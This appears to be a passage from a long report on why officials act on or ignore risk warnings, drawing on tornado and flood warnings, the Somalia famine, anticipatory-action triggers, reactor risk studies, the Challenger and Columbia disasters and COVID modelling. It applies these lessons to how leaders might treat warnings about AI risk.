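These cases give some support to the view that structure makes a warning harder to dismiss. A fault tree might have pointed to a cheap safeguard in 2001, and a written breakdown would have shown how much the Israeli estimates of 1973 and 2023 depended on a belief about the enemy's intentions. But in 2023 officers had the attackers' own plan, which was more specific than any risk model, and they explained it away. Allon's reaction suggests that a modeller is more likely to get a minister's attention by starting with the step that will surprise the minister most and giving the total afterwards.

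The view that leaders discount models, and often should, seems half right. Officials ignored the forecasting platforms more than they distrusted them, and the forecasts they ignored had beaten their own analysts. The flawed estimates of 1975 support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities for events without close precedents. Yet none of the disasters here began with a leader who trusted a model too much. A leader who rejects an unreliable estimate still has to rely on someone's judgment, which may be less reliable. Israeli leaders in 1973 relied on a confident expert, and the Gaza border in 2023 was thinly defended because experienced officers were sure they understood Hamas.

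Betts's argument that policy and incentives matter more than analysis explains the most. It fits Zelensky's fear for the economy, the policy of sparing Hamas, and the analysts who had nothing to gain from a better forecast. It fits less well with Meir, who changed course within hours, with Nimitz, or with the American officials who closed embassies in 2001. In those cases the danger was close and specific, and the leaders could order the response themselves. Meyer and colleagues' work gives another reason for caution about the argument, because a leader who does not know which of many warners to believe may look from outside like one who does not want to believe any of them.

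The heads of AI companies probably have less reason to heed warnings than any of these leaders. Meir and Bush had a clear duty to stop an attack and gained nothing from the enemy's preparations, whereas an AI company earns money from the system the warning is about. The closer parallel in this record may be the middle manager who saw an accurate forecasting tool as a threat to his own standing.

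## Which disaster warnings lead to action

Weather offices warn so often that researchers can count the responses, whereas historians of surprise attacks have few cases to study. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year, and roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Because most weather forecasts come from formal models, people have also had more chances in this field than in any other to learn whether to trust a model's warnings. Nautilus reports that deaths from weather-related disasters have fallen by about two-thirds in fifty years, and the World Meteorological Organization credits better disaster management and early warning.

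Most of the experiments on disaster warnings are on householders, who hear a siren and decide whether to go down to the cellar. The head of an AI company is more like an official who reads a forecast and decides whether to evacuate a valley or release relief money, and who may have to answer for the decision if no disaster follows.

### A probability or an instruction

A forecaster can tell people the probability of a harm or tell them what to do about it. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared the two approaches in a game with 240 students at an American university. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. They knew a loss would occur in about half the rounds. Under the cost-loss rule, players whose cost was 75 tokens did better by paying only when the probability of a loss was above 75%, so their best plan without a forecast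 was to take the risk every time.

Players saw either the probability for each round, advice to pay or take the risk, both, or neither. The table shows how often players whose cost was 75 made the better choice.

| What players saw | Rounds when paying was better | Rounds when taking the risk was better |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
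| Both | 82% | 83% |

People who warn about AI usually ask leaders to abandon their normal course, as players here had to do to follow the advice to pay. Players did so far more often when shown a probability than when shown an instruction. Players whose cost was only 25 normally paid, so for them the surprising forecast was the reassuring one. They too followed it more often when it came as a probability (94%) than as advice (68%).

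Bolton and Katok think false alarms do more to discourage people from following instructions than probabilities, because instructions sound certain. Someone who hears "80%" expects no loss one time in five, while someone who hears "pay" may see a false alarm as a mistake. Bolton and Katok estimate that ten more wrong forecasts cut a player's odds of following a forecast that called for changing course by about 40% if the player saw probabilities, and by about 60% if the player saw only advice.

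In a second study, with 118 students at another university, some players were told how the advice had been worked out from the cost, the loss and the probability. The explanation made no clear difference, but players who saw the probability were again more likely to pay when paying was better. Likewise, an executive may be less impressed by hearing that a rigorous method produced a recommendation than by seeing the number. But a sentence about the method is much less than a full breakdown. The game also used exact probabilities and showed the true outcome after every round, an advantage nobody has with AI.

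In a similar experiment, people decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied how often a computer aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people were less likely to follow the aid when 38 of its 56 recommendations were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were, though the effect was moderate. Very low false-alarm rates also led to worse decisions, presumably because an aid that seldom recommends salt misses some freezing nights. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate had no significant effect, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

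Percentages also did best in an experiment closer to a real emergency. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, showed 489 students 40 simulated storms, with seven forecasts for each as it approached. Students lost at least 303 points if they went to a shelter and 1,500 if a tornado caught them outside one, so sheltering at once was worthwhile if the chance of a tornado was above about 20%. Those who saw percentages understood the danger better, trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions than those who saw the official terms "watch" and "warning" or a colour code. Those who saw colours trusted the forecasts least, overestimated the chance of a tornado and confused its likelihood with its strength. A minister looking at a red box on a chart of AI risks may likewise not know whether it means that a disaster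 is likely or that it would be severe.

A systematic review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that this generally improves decisions. Better decisions do not always mean more action. An American tornado warning gives everyone in a mapped area the same message, although the danger varies within it. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) describes two experiments that added probabilities to the map. People understood the danger better and trusted the warning more. When the area included every place with at least a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made more correct decisions about sheltering where the chance was high, but fewer correct ones where it was low. Overall, their decisions were no better than those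 of people who saw only the area's outline. Probabilities did improve decisions when the area included only places with at least about a 30% chance.

This is a problem for AI warnings because their probabilities are usually low. A leader may assume the worst on reading "warning" but relax on reading "10%", even if the loss would be large enough to make a 10% chance alarming. The Israeli official who called a 10-point rise in the risk of war a small difference reacted this way. Players who saw both a probability and a recommendation did nearly as well as the better group in each column of the table, so someone warning of a low-probability disaster should probably also say what action the risk justifies and why.

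### Saying what the weather will do

Weather offices have also tried impact-based warnings, which describe the damage a storm will do as well as its wind speed or rainfall. The New Zealand survey and the field experiment described earlier found that such warnings did not make people act more, although other surveys had found that they did.

The field experiment *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* offers a possible reason for the conflict. The earlier surveys used imaginary storms, and people who feel no threat may process a warning differently from people who are afraid.

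Leaders who read AI warnings are mostly like the people in the surveys, in that they aren't experiencing the danger as they read. They may therefore be more willing than people in immediate danger to read a description of how a harm would unfold, and more easily persuaded by it. But the surveys measured intentions, and a leader's intention to act can fade just as easily once it becomes clear what they would have to give up.

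Impacts are also harder to forecast than weather. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes an extreme storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. The flooding and damage on shore depended on the tide, the shape of the coast and seabed, and small changes in the storm, which models capture imperfectly. A forecast of flooded streets can therefore be wrong in more ways than a forecast of big waves. Similarly, an estimate of the damage criminals will do with an AI system can be wrong in more ways than the test score it is based on.

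### Do people tire of false alarms?

People may respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect, and tornado studies have produced mixed evidence on whether it exists.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, analyzes American tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. After they allowed for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They also concluded that the weather service could not save lives by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer to reduce false alarms, because the gains and losses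 would roughly cancel.

Casualty records don't show what people did when they heard the warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed households within a month of severe weather and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. They estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower where the share of warnings that were false alarms was 10 percentage points higher.

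Yet these people had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), 65% rated them 1 or 2, although false alarms made up more than half of warnings in most areas. People are unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of a failure rate they haven't noticed. The effect might work through other people, for example if neighbours stop reacting, but that is a guess.

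A larger study found no such link. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, people guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true average for their counties was about 87%. The true percentage predicted neither their guesses nor whether they had protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Most of the emotions people reported after a false alarm were pleasant, mainly relief and gratitude, and 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time.

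These findings may be weak evidence against the false-alarm effect. The average participant's county had issued only about 13 tornado warnings in five years. If every county had the same underlying false-alarm ratio of 87%, the recorded ratios would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The actual standard deviation was 15, so much of the difference between counties was probably noise, which would hide a modest effect. People also tend to give flattering accounts of what they will do after a false alarm. The evidence for the effect has a limitation too, because counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure.

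An experiment avoids these problems because researchers decide who gets the false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, asked people in Britain over ten rounds how much of a 500-point budget they would spend to protect themselves from an extreme season. A warning appeared whenever the forecast gave an extreme season at least a 60% chance. One group saw accurate forecasts, and about 72% of its warnings came true. For a second group, the researchers showed some low risks as high ones, so only about 43% of the warnings came true. The second group then spent less on protection after a warning. This effect was small compared with that of the forecast probability, which people still responded to.

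A third group got forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. They later paid more for protection with or without a warning, and when there was a warning, they gave less weight to its probability. This made them more likely to overspend on small risks. An unforeseen AI accident could have the same effect on governments, which might then act on weak warnings as readily as on strong ones.

The evidence suggests that false alarms make people only modestly less responsive to later warnings, and that people still respond to a stated probability after earlier warnings have proved wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, and advises agencies to be open about their uncertainty. Gizmodo's *Warning Fatigue Might Have Made Texas Floods Deadlier* reports that some experts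 blamed warning fatigue after the Texas floods of July 2025. But Kerr County also lacked a comprehensive flood monitoring system, so fatigue may explain only part of what happened.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give. A forecaster accused of giving a warning without good reason can show the radar image. If someone puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at 10% and the year passes without one, they have no equivalent evidence that the danger was real.

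### Warnings from a government or from a machine

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted the government's warnings more than AI's. Their trust and their intention to protect themselves both rose when the two sources agreed. When the sources conflicted, participants considered how much they would regret a wrong choice and tended to follow whichever warning indicated greater danger.

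Government weather warnings also depend on computer models, so the experiments don't show that people distrust calculation. The result may have more to do with whether people know the institution issuing the warning and can blame it. The same AI risk estimate may therefore carry more weight if a national regulator publishes it than if the modellers do.

In another Chinese survey experiment, with 619 people, warnings from AI, from experts and from both together all affected how people prepared for disasters (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's title, *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior: Why experts + AI < 2?*, implies that the second source added less than one might expect. A government that already has a panel of respected scientists may therefore be little more persuasive if it adds an AI-generated estimate, though it may gain information.

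The preference for the more alarming of two conflicting warnings may not extend to AI companies. A householder who prepares for a flood that never comes loses an afternoon, but an executive who halts a product because of the more alarming estimate could lose the market, and so will probably imagine regretting either choice.

### Somalia, 2011

Officials' responses are harder to count, so the evidence comes from individual disasters. The 2011 famine in Somalia is the standard example of an early warning that did not bring early help. From the second half of 2010, the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a unit of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization repeatedly warned of a severe drought. The rains failed at the end of that year. In March 2011 the forecasters said that parts of the south could face famine if the spring rains also failed, and those rains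 were poor.

Aid rose sharply only after the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July. Researchers later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. UN officials have often said that about half of the victims died before the declaration.

The formal threshold for that declaration requires that, in the affected area, at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people are dying each day. Donors did respond to a number, but it measured deaths that had already happened. An AI policy that requires proof of serious harm before anyone acts would have the same flaw.

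Several obstacles to acting on the forecasts were unrelated to their quality. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had threatened or expelled aid agencies, and the World Food Programme had suspended most of its work there in January 2010. Charities feared prosecution under American counterterrorism law if supplies reached the group. Rob Bailey, who studied the delay for the London think tank Chatham House, argued that donor governments saw more political risk in wasting or losing aid than in responding late. A particular minister would face the scandal if money reached an armed group, while the blame for a late response is easily shared.

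Forecasters warned of famine in Somalia again around the start of 2017. Donors gave more money sooner than they had in 2011, and the United Nations did not declare a famine, although researchers estimate that the crisis still caused about 45,000 deaths. The forecasters' methods had not changed much, so a better kind of warning can't explain most of the difference. Aid agencies could reach more people, partly by sending cash to mobile phones, and officials remembered the 2011 famine.

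### Money that moves when a forecast crosses a line

Humanitarian organisations concluded that they should decide how to respond before the forecast arrives, an approach they call anticipatory action. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* traces this approach to cases in which poor communication, weak local capacity, or a lack of money or political will kept warnings from leading to timely action. The Red Cross has tested its version, forecast-based financing, since the mid-2010s. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund began its own pilots in 2020.

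A scheme of this kind has a pre-agreed trigger, a list of actions, and money set aside in advance. The Bangladesh pilot used a two-stage trigger. Agencies prepared when a global river model gave at least a 50% chance of a severe flood on the Jamuna about ten days ahead, and they acted when the national forecast confirmed the danger about five days ahead. This limits the cost of false alarms, because the earlier, less certain forecast triggers only cheap steps.

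To choose a threshold, planners can run a forecasting model on past weather and count the results each threshold would have produced. In the invented example below, a river has had ten severe floods in 40 years, and each response costs $1 million. The last two columns show the savings after subtracting the cost of all responses, if acting before a flood avoids $2 million or $4 million of harm.

| Act when the forecast chance is at least | Responses | Floods caught | Responses in vain | Floods missed | Net saving at $2 million a flood | Net saving at $4 million a flood |
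|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 9 | 7 | 1 | $2 million | $20 million |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | $4 million | $18 million |
| 70% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | $3 million | $11 million |

If acting early avoids $2 million of harm, the 50% threshold is best, but if it avoids $4 million, planners should use 30%, even though almost half of the responses will then be in vain. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the choice of threshold depends on how well the action works. The table also shows that at the 50% threshold, the fund's planners should expect ten responses in 40 years, at an average cost of $250,000 a year.

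Donors to the fund pay for the false alarms. They accept in advance that some responses will prove unnecessary, and local organisations do not have to return money they spent preparing for a flood that never came. In 2011 a donor who sent money early took a personal risk. With an agreed trigger, an official who releases the money is following a rule the donors approved, and has to explain any decision to hold it back.

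In July 2020 the Bangladesh trigger released about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used part of it to send about $53 to each of more than 20,000 poor households as the river rose. Researchers for the Centre for Disaster Protection compared households that received the money with eligible ones that did not. They found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood and were still eating somewhat better three months later.

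These were useful results from a small payment, but households were not randomly chosen to receive it, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand. The comparison was also with no payment, so it is weaker evidence of how much better early cash is than the same cash after the flood. The flood did come in this case, and a full evaluation of the trigger would include payments that no flood followed. Those payments would not be entirely wasted, because a poor family can use $53 in a dry year.

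### The Ahr valley, July 2021

A warning threshold may have little effect if no action is attached to it. On the night of 14–15 July 2021, a flood killed about 135 people in the valley of the Ahr, a small river in western Germany. The national weather service had already warned of extreme rain. On the afternoon of the 14th, the state's environment agency forecast that the river would rise above 5 metres at the village of Altenahr, where the record since measurements began in the 1940s was 3.71 metres. At 5.17 p.m. the agency raised its warning for the river to the highest level.

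In the early evening a new run of the model lowered the forecast to about 4 metres, and later runs raised it again. The flood then destroyed the gauge, and researchers later estimated that the water peaked at around 10 metres. At about 11 p.m., nearly six hours after the highest warning, the district authority told people living within 50 metres of the river to leave. By then the flood had wrecked villages upstream.

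Even the lowest of those forecasts was above the record. A rule to evacuate the riverbanks when the forecast passed the previous record would have sent people out that afternoon, and the dip in the early evening would not have cancelled the evacuation. Instead, officials had to decide during the emergency whether the forecast was serious enough to order one, while the forecasts fell and then rose.

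The forecasts were also far too low, and officials had little idea what 5 metres would do. Floods in 1804 and 1910 were much bigger than the 2016 flood, but they came before the modern records that officials used for their flood maps. Annegret Thieken of the University of Potsdam and her colleagues surveyed 1,315 people affected by the floods in two German states, and published the results in 2023. About a third had received no warning. Of those who had, 85% did not expect very severe flooding, and 46% did not know how to protect themselves. This is the best argument for impact-based warnings, because a level in metres means little to people who have never seen the river reach it. The field experiment's result may not apply to a disaster this far outside people's experience.

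Failures to pass on warnings are common elsewhere too. The Global Disaster Preparedness Centre's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All* uses 15 studies in 14 countries to explain why warnings often fail to protect isolated and poor communities.

Prosecutors investigated the head of the Ahr district for negligent homicide but closed the case in 2024 because they could not prove that earlier action would have saved particular victims. A leader who ignored a warning about AI could probably use the same defense. A trigger agreed in advance would make it easier to hold the leader responsible, since investigators could at least check whether the trigger was met and whether the leader took the agreed action.

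### What AI warnings lack

Trigger schemes can carry over to AI. A government could set the threshold, the response and the source of the money before a dangerous system exists, and let an early, uncertain sign trigger cheap steps such as extra testing. It could also use a sign that comes well before the harm, such as an AI system's ability to help with part of an attack. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are based on this idea.

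The method for choosing a threshold carries over badly to AI takeover, because modellers have no past takeovers to test one on. Waiting for a record would not help much. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 1%, and a minister thinks they are equally likely to be right. After a quiet year, the minister should still give the first analyst a 48% chance of being right, and after ten quiet years, 28%. If the catastrophe does come, the evidence arrives too late to use. Fraud and ordinary cyberattacks are better candidates for a modelled trigger, because they happen often enough to check the forecasts within a year or two.

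Setting a flood threshold does not change the river's level, but an AI company might adjust a system until it scores just below a threshold, or choose a test it expects to pass. A trigger for AI therefore needs an outside body to do the measuring.

False alarms about AI would also be harder to pay for. The Bangladesh fund spent a few million dollars, and the money went to people who needed it. A pause in AI development could cost a company billions and benefit its rivals. Donors covered the loss for the officials who had to act in Bangladesh, but nobody has set aside money to do the same for an AI company. A government could make every company pause at the same threshold. Each company would still bear the cost of delay, but it would not have to fear that a rival would take its customers. Steps that are useful even if the danger does not appear, such as better protection against theft, are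 easier to agree on, as cash for poor families was, because much less is lost if the forecast is wrong.

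## When formal analysis gave the warning: reactors, spaceflight and epidemics

The engineers who first estimated the risk of a reactor meltdown had almost no meltdowns to check their estimates against, while flood forecasters can check a model against decades of river levels. That puts the engineers closer to people who model AI catastrophes. Official inquiries into reactors, spacecraft and epidemics also questioned the people involved and published what they had known at the time.

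### A reactor study that reassured too much

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how dangerous reactors were. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine, a commission official, directed the three-year, $3 million study. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, some officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing them with other dangers. The finished study, known as WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975. It applied fault and event trees to two plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The press release put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion.

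The trees also contained a warning that small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown. Regulators had built their rules mainly around the sudden break of a large pipe. An engineer could have acted on the warning without accepting the overall estimate of 1 in 20,000. But the government presented the study as reassurance, and people argued about that estimate.

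After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study's summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor safety in 1975, appointed seven reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) thought the trees were the best tool available. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that it greatly understated the uncertainty. Data were scarce, and nobody knew how to estimate the chance that a single cause, such as a fire, would disable several safety systems at once. AI risk modellers have the same difficulty when the steps of an attack are correlated. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but agreed that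 its error ranges were much too narrow.

The commission accepted the review on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable, while supporting wider use of the method. Staff could use trees to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

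The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast days later, told viewers that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. But according to an archive record released by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024), the commission replied to a letter from that month that it had accepted Lewis's report but had not withdrawn support for the study. The distinction may not have mattered much inside the agency either, since one official later recalled a "chilling effect on the staff".

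Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. This was a small leak made worse by operator error, and an engineer had given the same warning informally. Operators had made a similar mistake with a stuck valve at an Ohio plant in 1977, and about a year before Three Mile Island an engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it sent none. Before the accident, the formal warning had as little effect as the informal one.

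American power reactors had by then run for a total of about 400 years. At the estimated rate of one melted core per 20,000 years of reactor operation, the chance of seeing one by then was about 2%. The accident is a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, but not proof, because one accident is little evidence and the study had analysed plants from two other manufacturers.

Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk analysis, and by 1982 the commission's chairman was describing it as important to licensing, new designs and inspection priorities. Regulators still use the risk estimates mainly to make comparisons. Under guidance from 1998, they will normally consider a change to a plant if it raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, as long as the plant keeps its conventional safety margins. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries,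 from aviation to finance, and found that all of them similarly combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else.

### Engineers who could not give a number

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA that cold rubber might seal the joint too slowly. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), a lot of soot had got past them. The engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

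Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that somebody on the conference call that followed had asked him to quantify his concern, and that he had said he couldn't because he had no data for it. In his account on the Online Ethics Center, he recalls that NASA asked several times. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch might ground the shuttle until April.

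Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company came back recommending a launch. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, and Lund said he realised only days later that Thiokol had been trying that evening to prove it wasn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that this proof would have been impossible, because the cold affected every joint and all but one held.

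The demand for a number therefore helped to defeat a correct judgment. Yet both sides already had the records needed for a rough calculation. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident plotted the flights with damaged seals against temperature, and the pattern became clear only when it added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 0.3%.

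In 1989 the statistician Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues estimated from the flight records that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was about 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. On assumptions generous to Mulloy, waiting for reliably warm weather would have cost $100 million and losing the shuttle would have cost $2 billion, not counting the crew. Under the cost-loss rule, it was then worth waiting if the risk was above 5%.

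This estimate might not have won the argument. It extends a pattern to temperatures 22 degrees colder than any flight, and a manager who had criticised Boisjoly's evidence could have made the same objection to a formula. NASA also had figures of its own, so a rule that only numbers count would have favoured whoever was more willing to supply one. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost.

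Four of the most senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, had chosen not to pass the objections on. Better analysis would not have helped these officials, because they received no warning.

### A damage model outside its range

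Seventeen years later NASA engineers did have a model. In January 2003 a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), an engineer spent part of the first weekend of the flight running Crater, a formula that estimates how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The engineer had used it only twice before. It predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick. If that was right, the heat of re-entry could reach the aluminium underneath.

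The engineers discounted the result because Crater had predicted deeper cuts in tests than actually occurred, so they considered it "conservative". Crater also ignored a dense, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But the debris in the tests was no larger than 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated the foam at about 1,200. In the formula, depth grows in proportion to length^0.45 × diameter^0.55, so for the same material and speed it gives a cut about 11 times deeper for the foam than for the largest cylinder in the tests. Nobody had checked whether this relationship held for anything so big, so Crater could have overestimated or underestimated the damage from the foam.

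Engineers had a separate formula for the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material, and had based it on tests with ice. According to this formula, debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not get through. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned, and its seven crew members died. Investigators later fired a similar block at a section of leading edge and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches wide.

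During Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing. Managers told them they had to show a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the photographs. As with Challenger, the burden of proof fell on the engineers, this time for a much smaller request. Suppose there was a 2% chance of fatal damage, and a 25% chance that NASA could save the crew if it knew. Photographs would have been worth taking if they cost less than 0.5% of the value of the shuttle and its crew, and they would have cost far less than that.

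The leaders received a much more reassuring message than the formula's result. At the meeting on 24 January, Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support team, said that analysts had used Crater, their "official evaluation tool", and that the analysis showed no potential for a burn-through, though he mentioned a lot of uncertainty. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, summarised this as a matter of repairing tiles after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the discussion. The engineers' judgment that the model was wrong had reassured the leaders, but they took it for the result of an analysis.

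Ham had also said at an earlier meeting that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. NASA later concluded, in a study for the board, that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had discovered the damage early enough. No rescue plan existed in January 2003, and managers already behind schedule on the International Space Station would not have welcomed a finding of serious damage.

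### The Imperial College model and the first British lockdown

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's COVID-19 Response Team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. Their computer model simulated infections spreading through households, schools and workplaces. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. Isolating the sick and protecting the old would roughly halve the deaths, but patients would still need about eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Only much wider restrictions, kept up or repeated until a vaccine arrived, would prevent this shortage. The same day the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

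The headline figure could be estimated without a simulation. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect about 2.4 others, and that the virus would kill about 0.9% of those infected. Under these assumptions, a textbook epidemic formula predicts that about 88% of people would catch the virus, compared with 81% in the simulation. In a population of 65 million, the formula's result implies about 510,000 deaths. The simulation was more useful for comparing policies, and Meyer, in a study of pandemic warnings, attributes some of its influence to that comparison.

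Ministers' advisers had had such numbers for two weeks. Grey and MacAskill reported that the government's committee of epidemic modellers warned on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths. The MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis' *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality* (2020), dated 6 March, dealt with when to bring in restrictions. On 9 March another Imperial professor, Steven Riley, urged the government to replace its strategy with something like a lockdown, according to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). Separate teams at Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had found that the existing strategy could lead to about 250,000 deaths. The government kept the strategy until mid-March.

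By then the government had new information about the current state of the epidemic. On 13 March its scientific advisers concluded that delays in the data had hidden many cases. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, later told Parliament that on 14 March he and others had warned Boris Johnson that the plan would overwhelm hospitals. Italy was already in lockdown. Ferguson's team wrote that they had reached their conclusion only in the previous few days, after data from Italy and Britain raised their estimate of how many patients would need intensive care.

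We can't separate the model's influence from the hospital data's, because the hospital data changed the model's results. The modelled death toll alone had not been enough to change policy. The published report probably made a change easier to explain and harder to delay, but the prime minister's advisers were already arguing for one.

The advisory system also made advisers less likely to make a clear request to ministers. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's report on political decisions, explains that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies gave a consensus view on scientific matters and did not formulate policy. The modellers could tell ministers what each policy would do, but others had to weigh the costs and choose. Ferguson's team stated that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications, so their analysis covered the loss in the cost-loss rule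 but not the cost.

The inquiry concluded that ministers acted too late, and that a compulsory lockdown was unavoidable by the time they considered it. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* reports that this is 48% of the total. The inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

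Johnston (2026) points out in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Ferguson's own team produced the modelling behind the 23,000 estimate. She reports an objection by Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right that nobody observed what would have happened with an earlier lockdown, but the direction of the estimate doesn't depend on one team's software. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many. The estimate is only about half of all deaths, presumably because people were already taking precautions. A count of deaths can't show whether the benefits of a lockdown justified the harm to education, work and health.

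### A model that governments accepted first

European governments used a model to set expensive policies on acid rain. In 1985 they had agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, regardless of how much damage each country's emissions did. For the next agreement, they wanted larger cuts where emissions did more harm. The RAINS model, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, estimated how much sulphur each country would emit, where the wind would carry it, how much each area's lakes and forests could absorb without harm (their "critical load"), and what each cut would cost.

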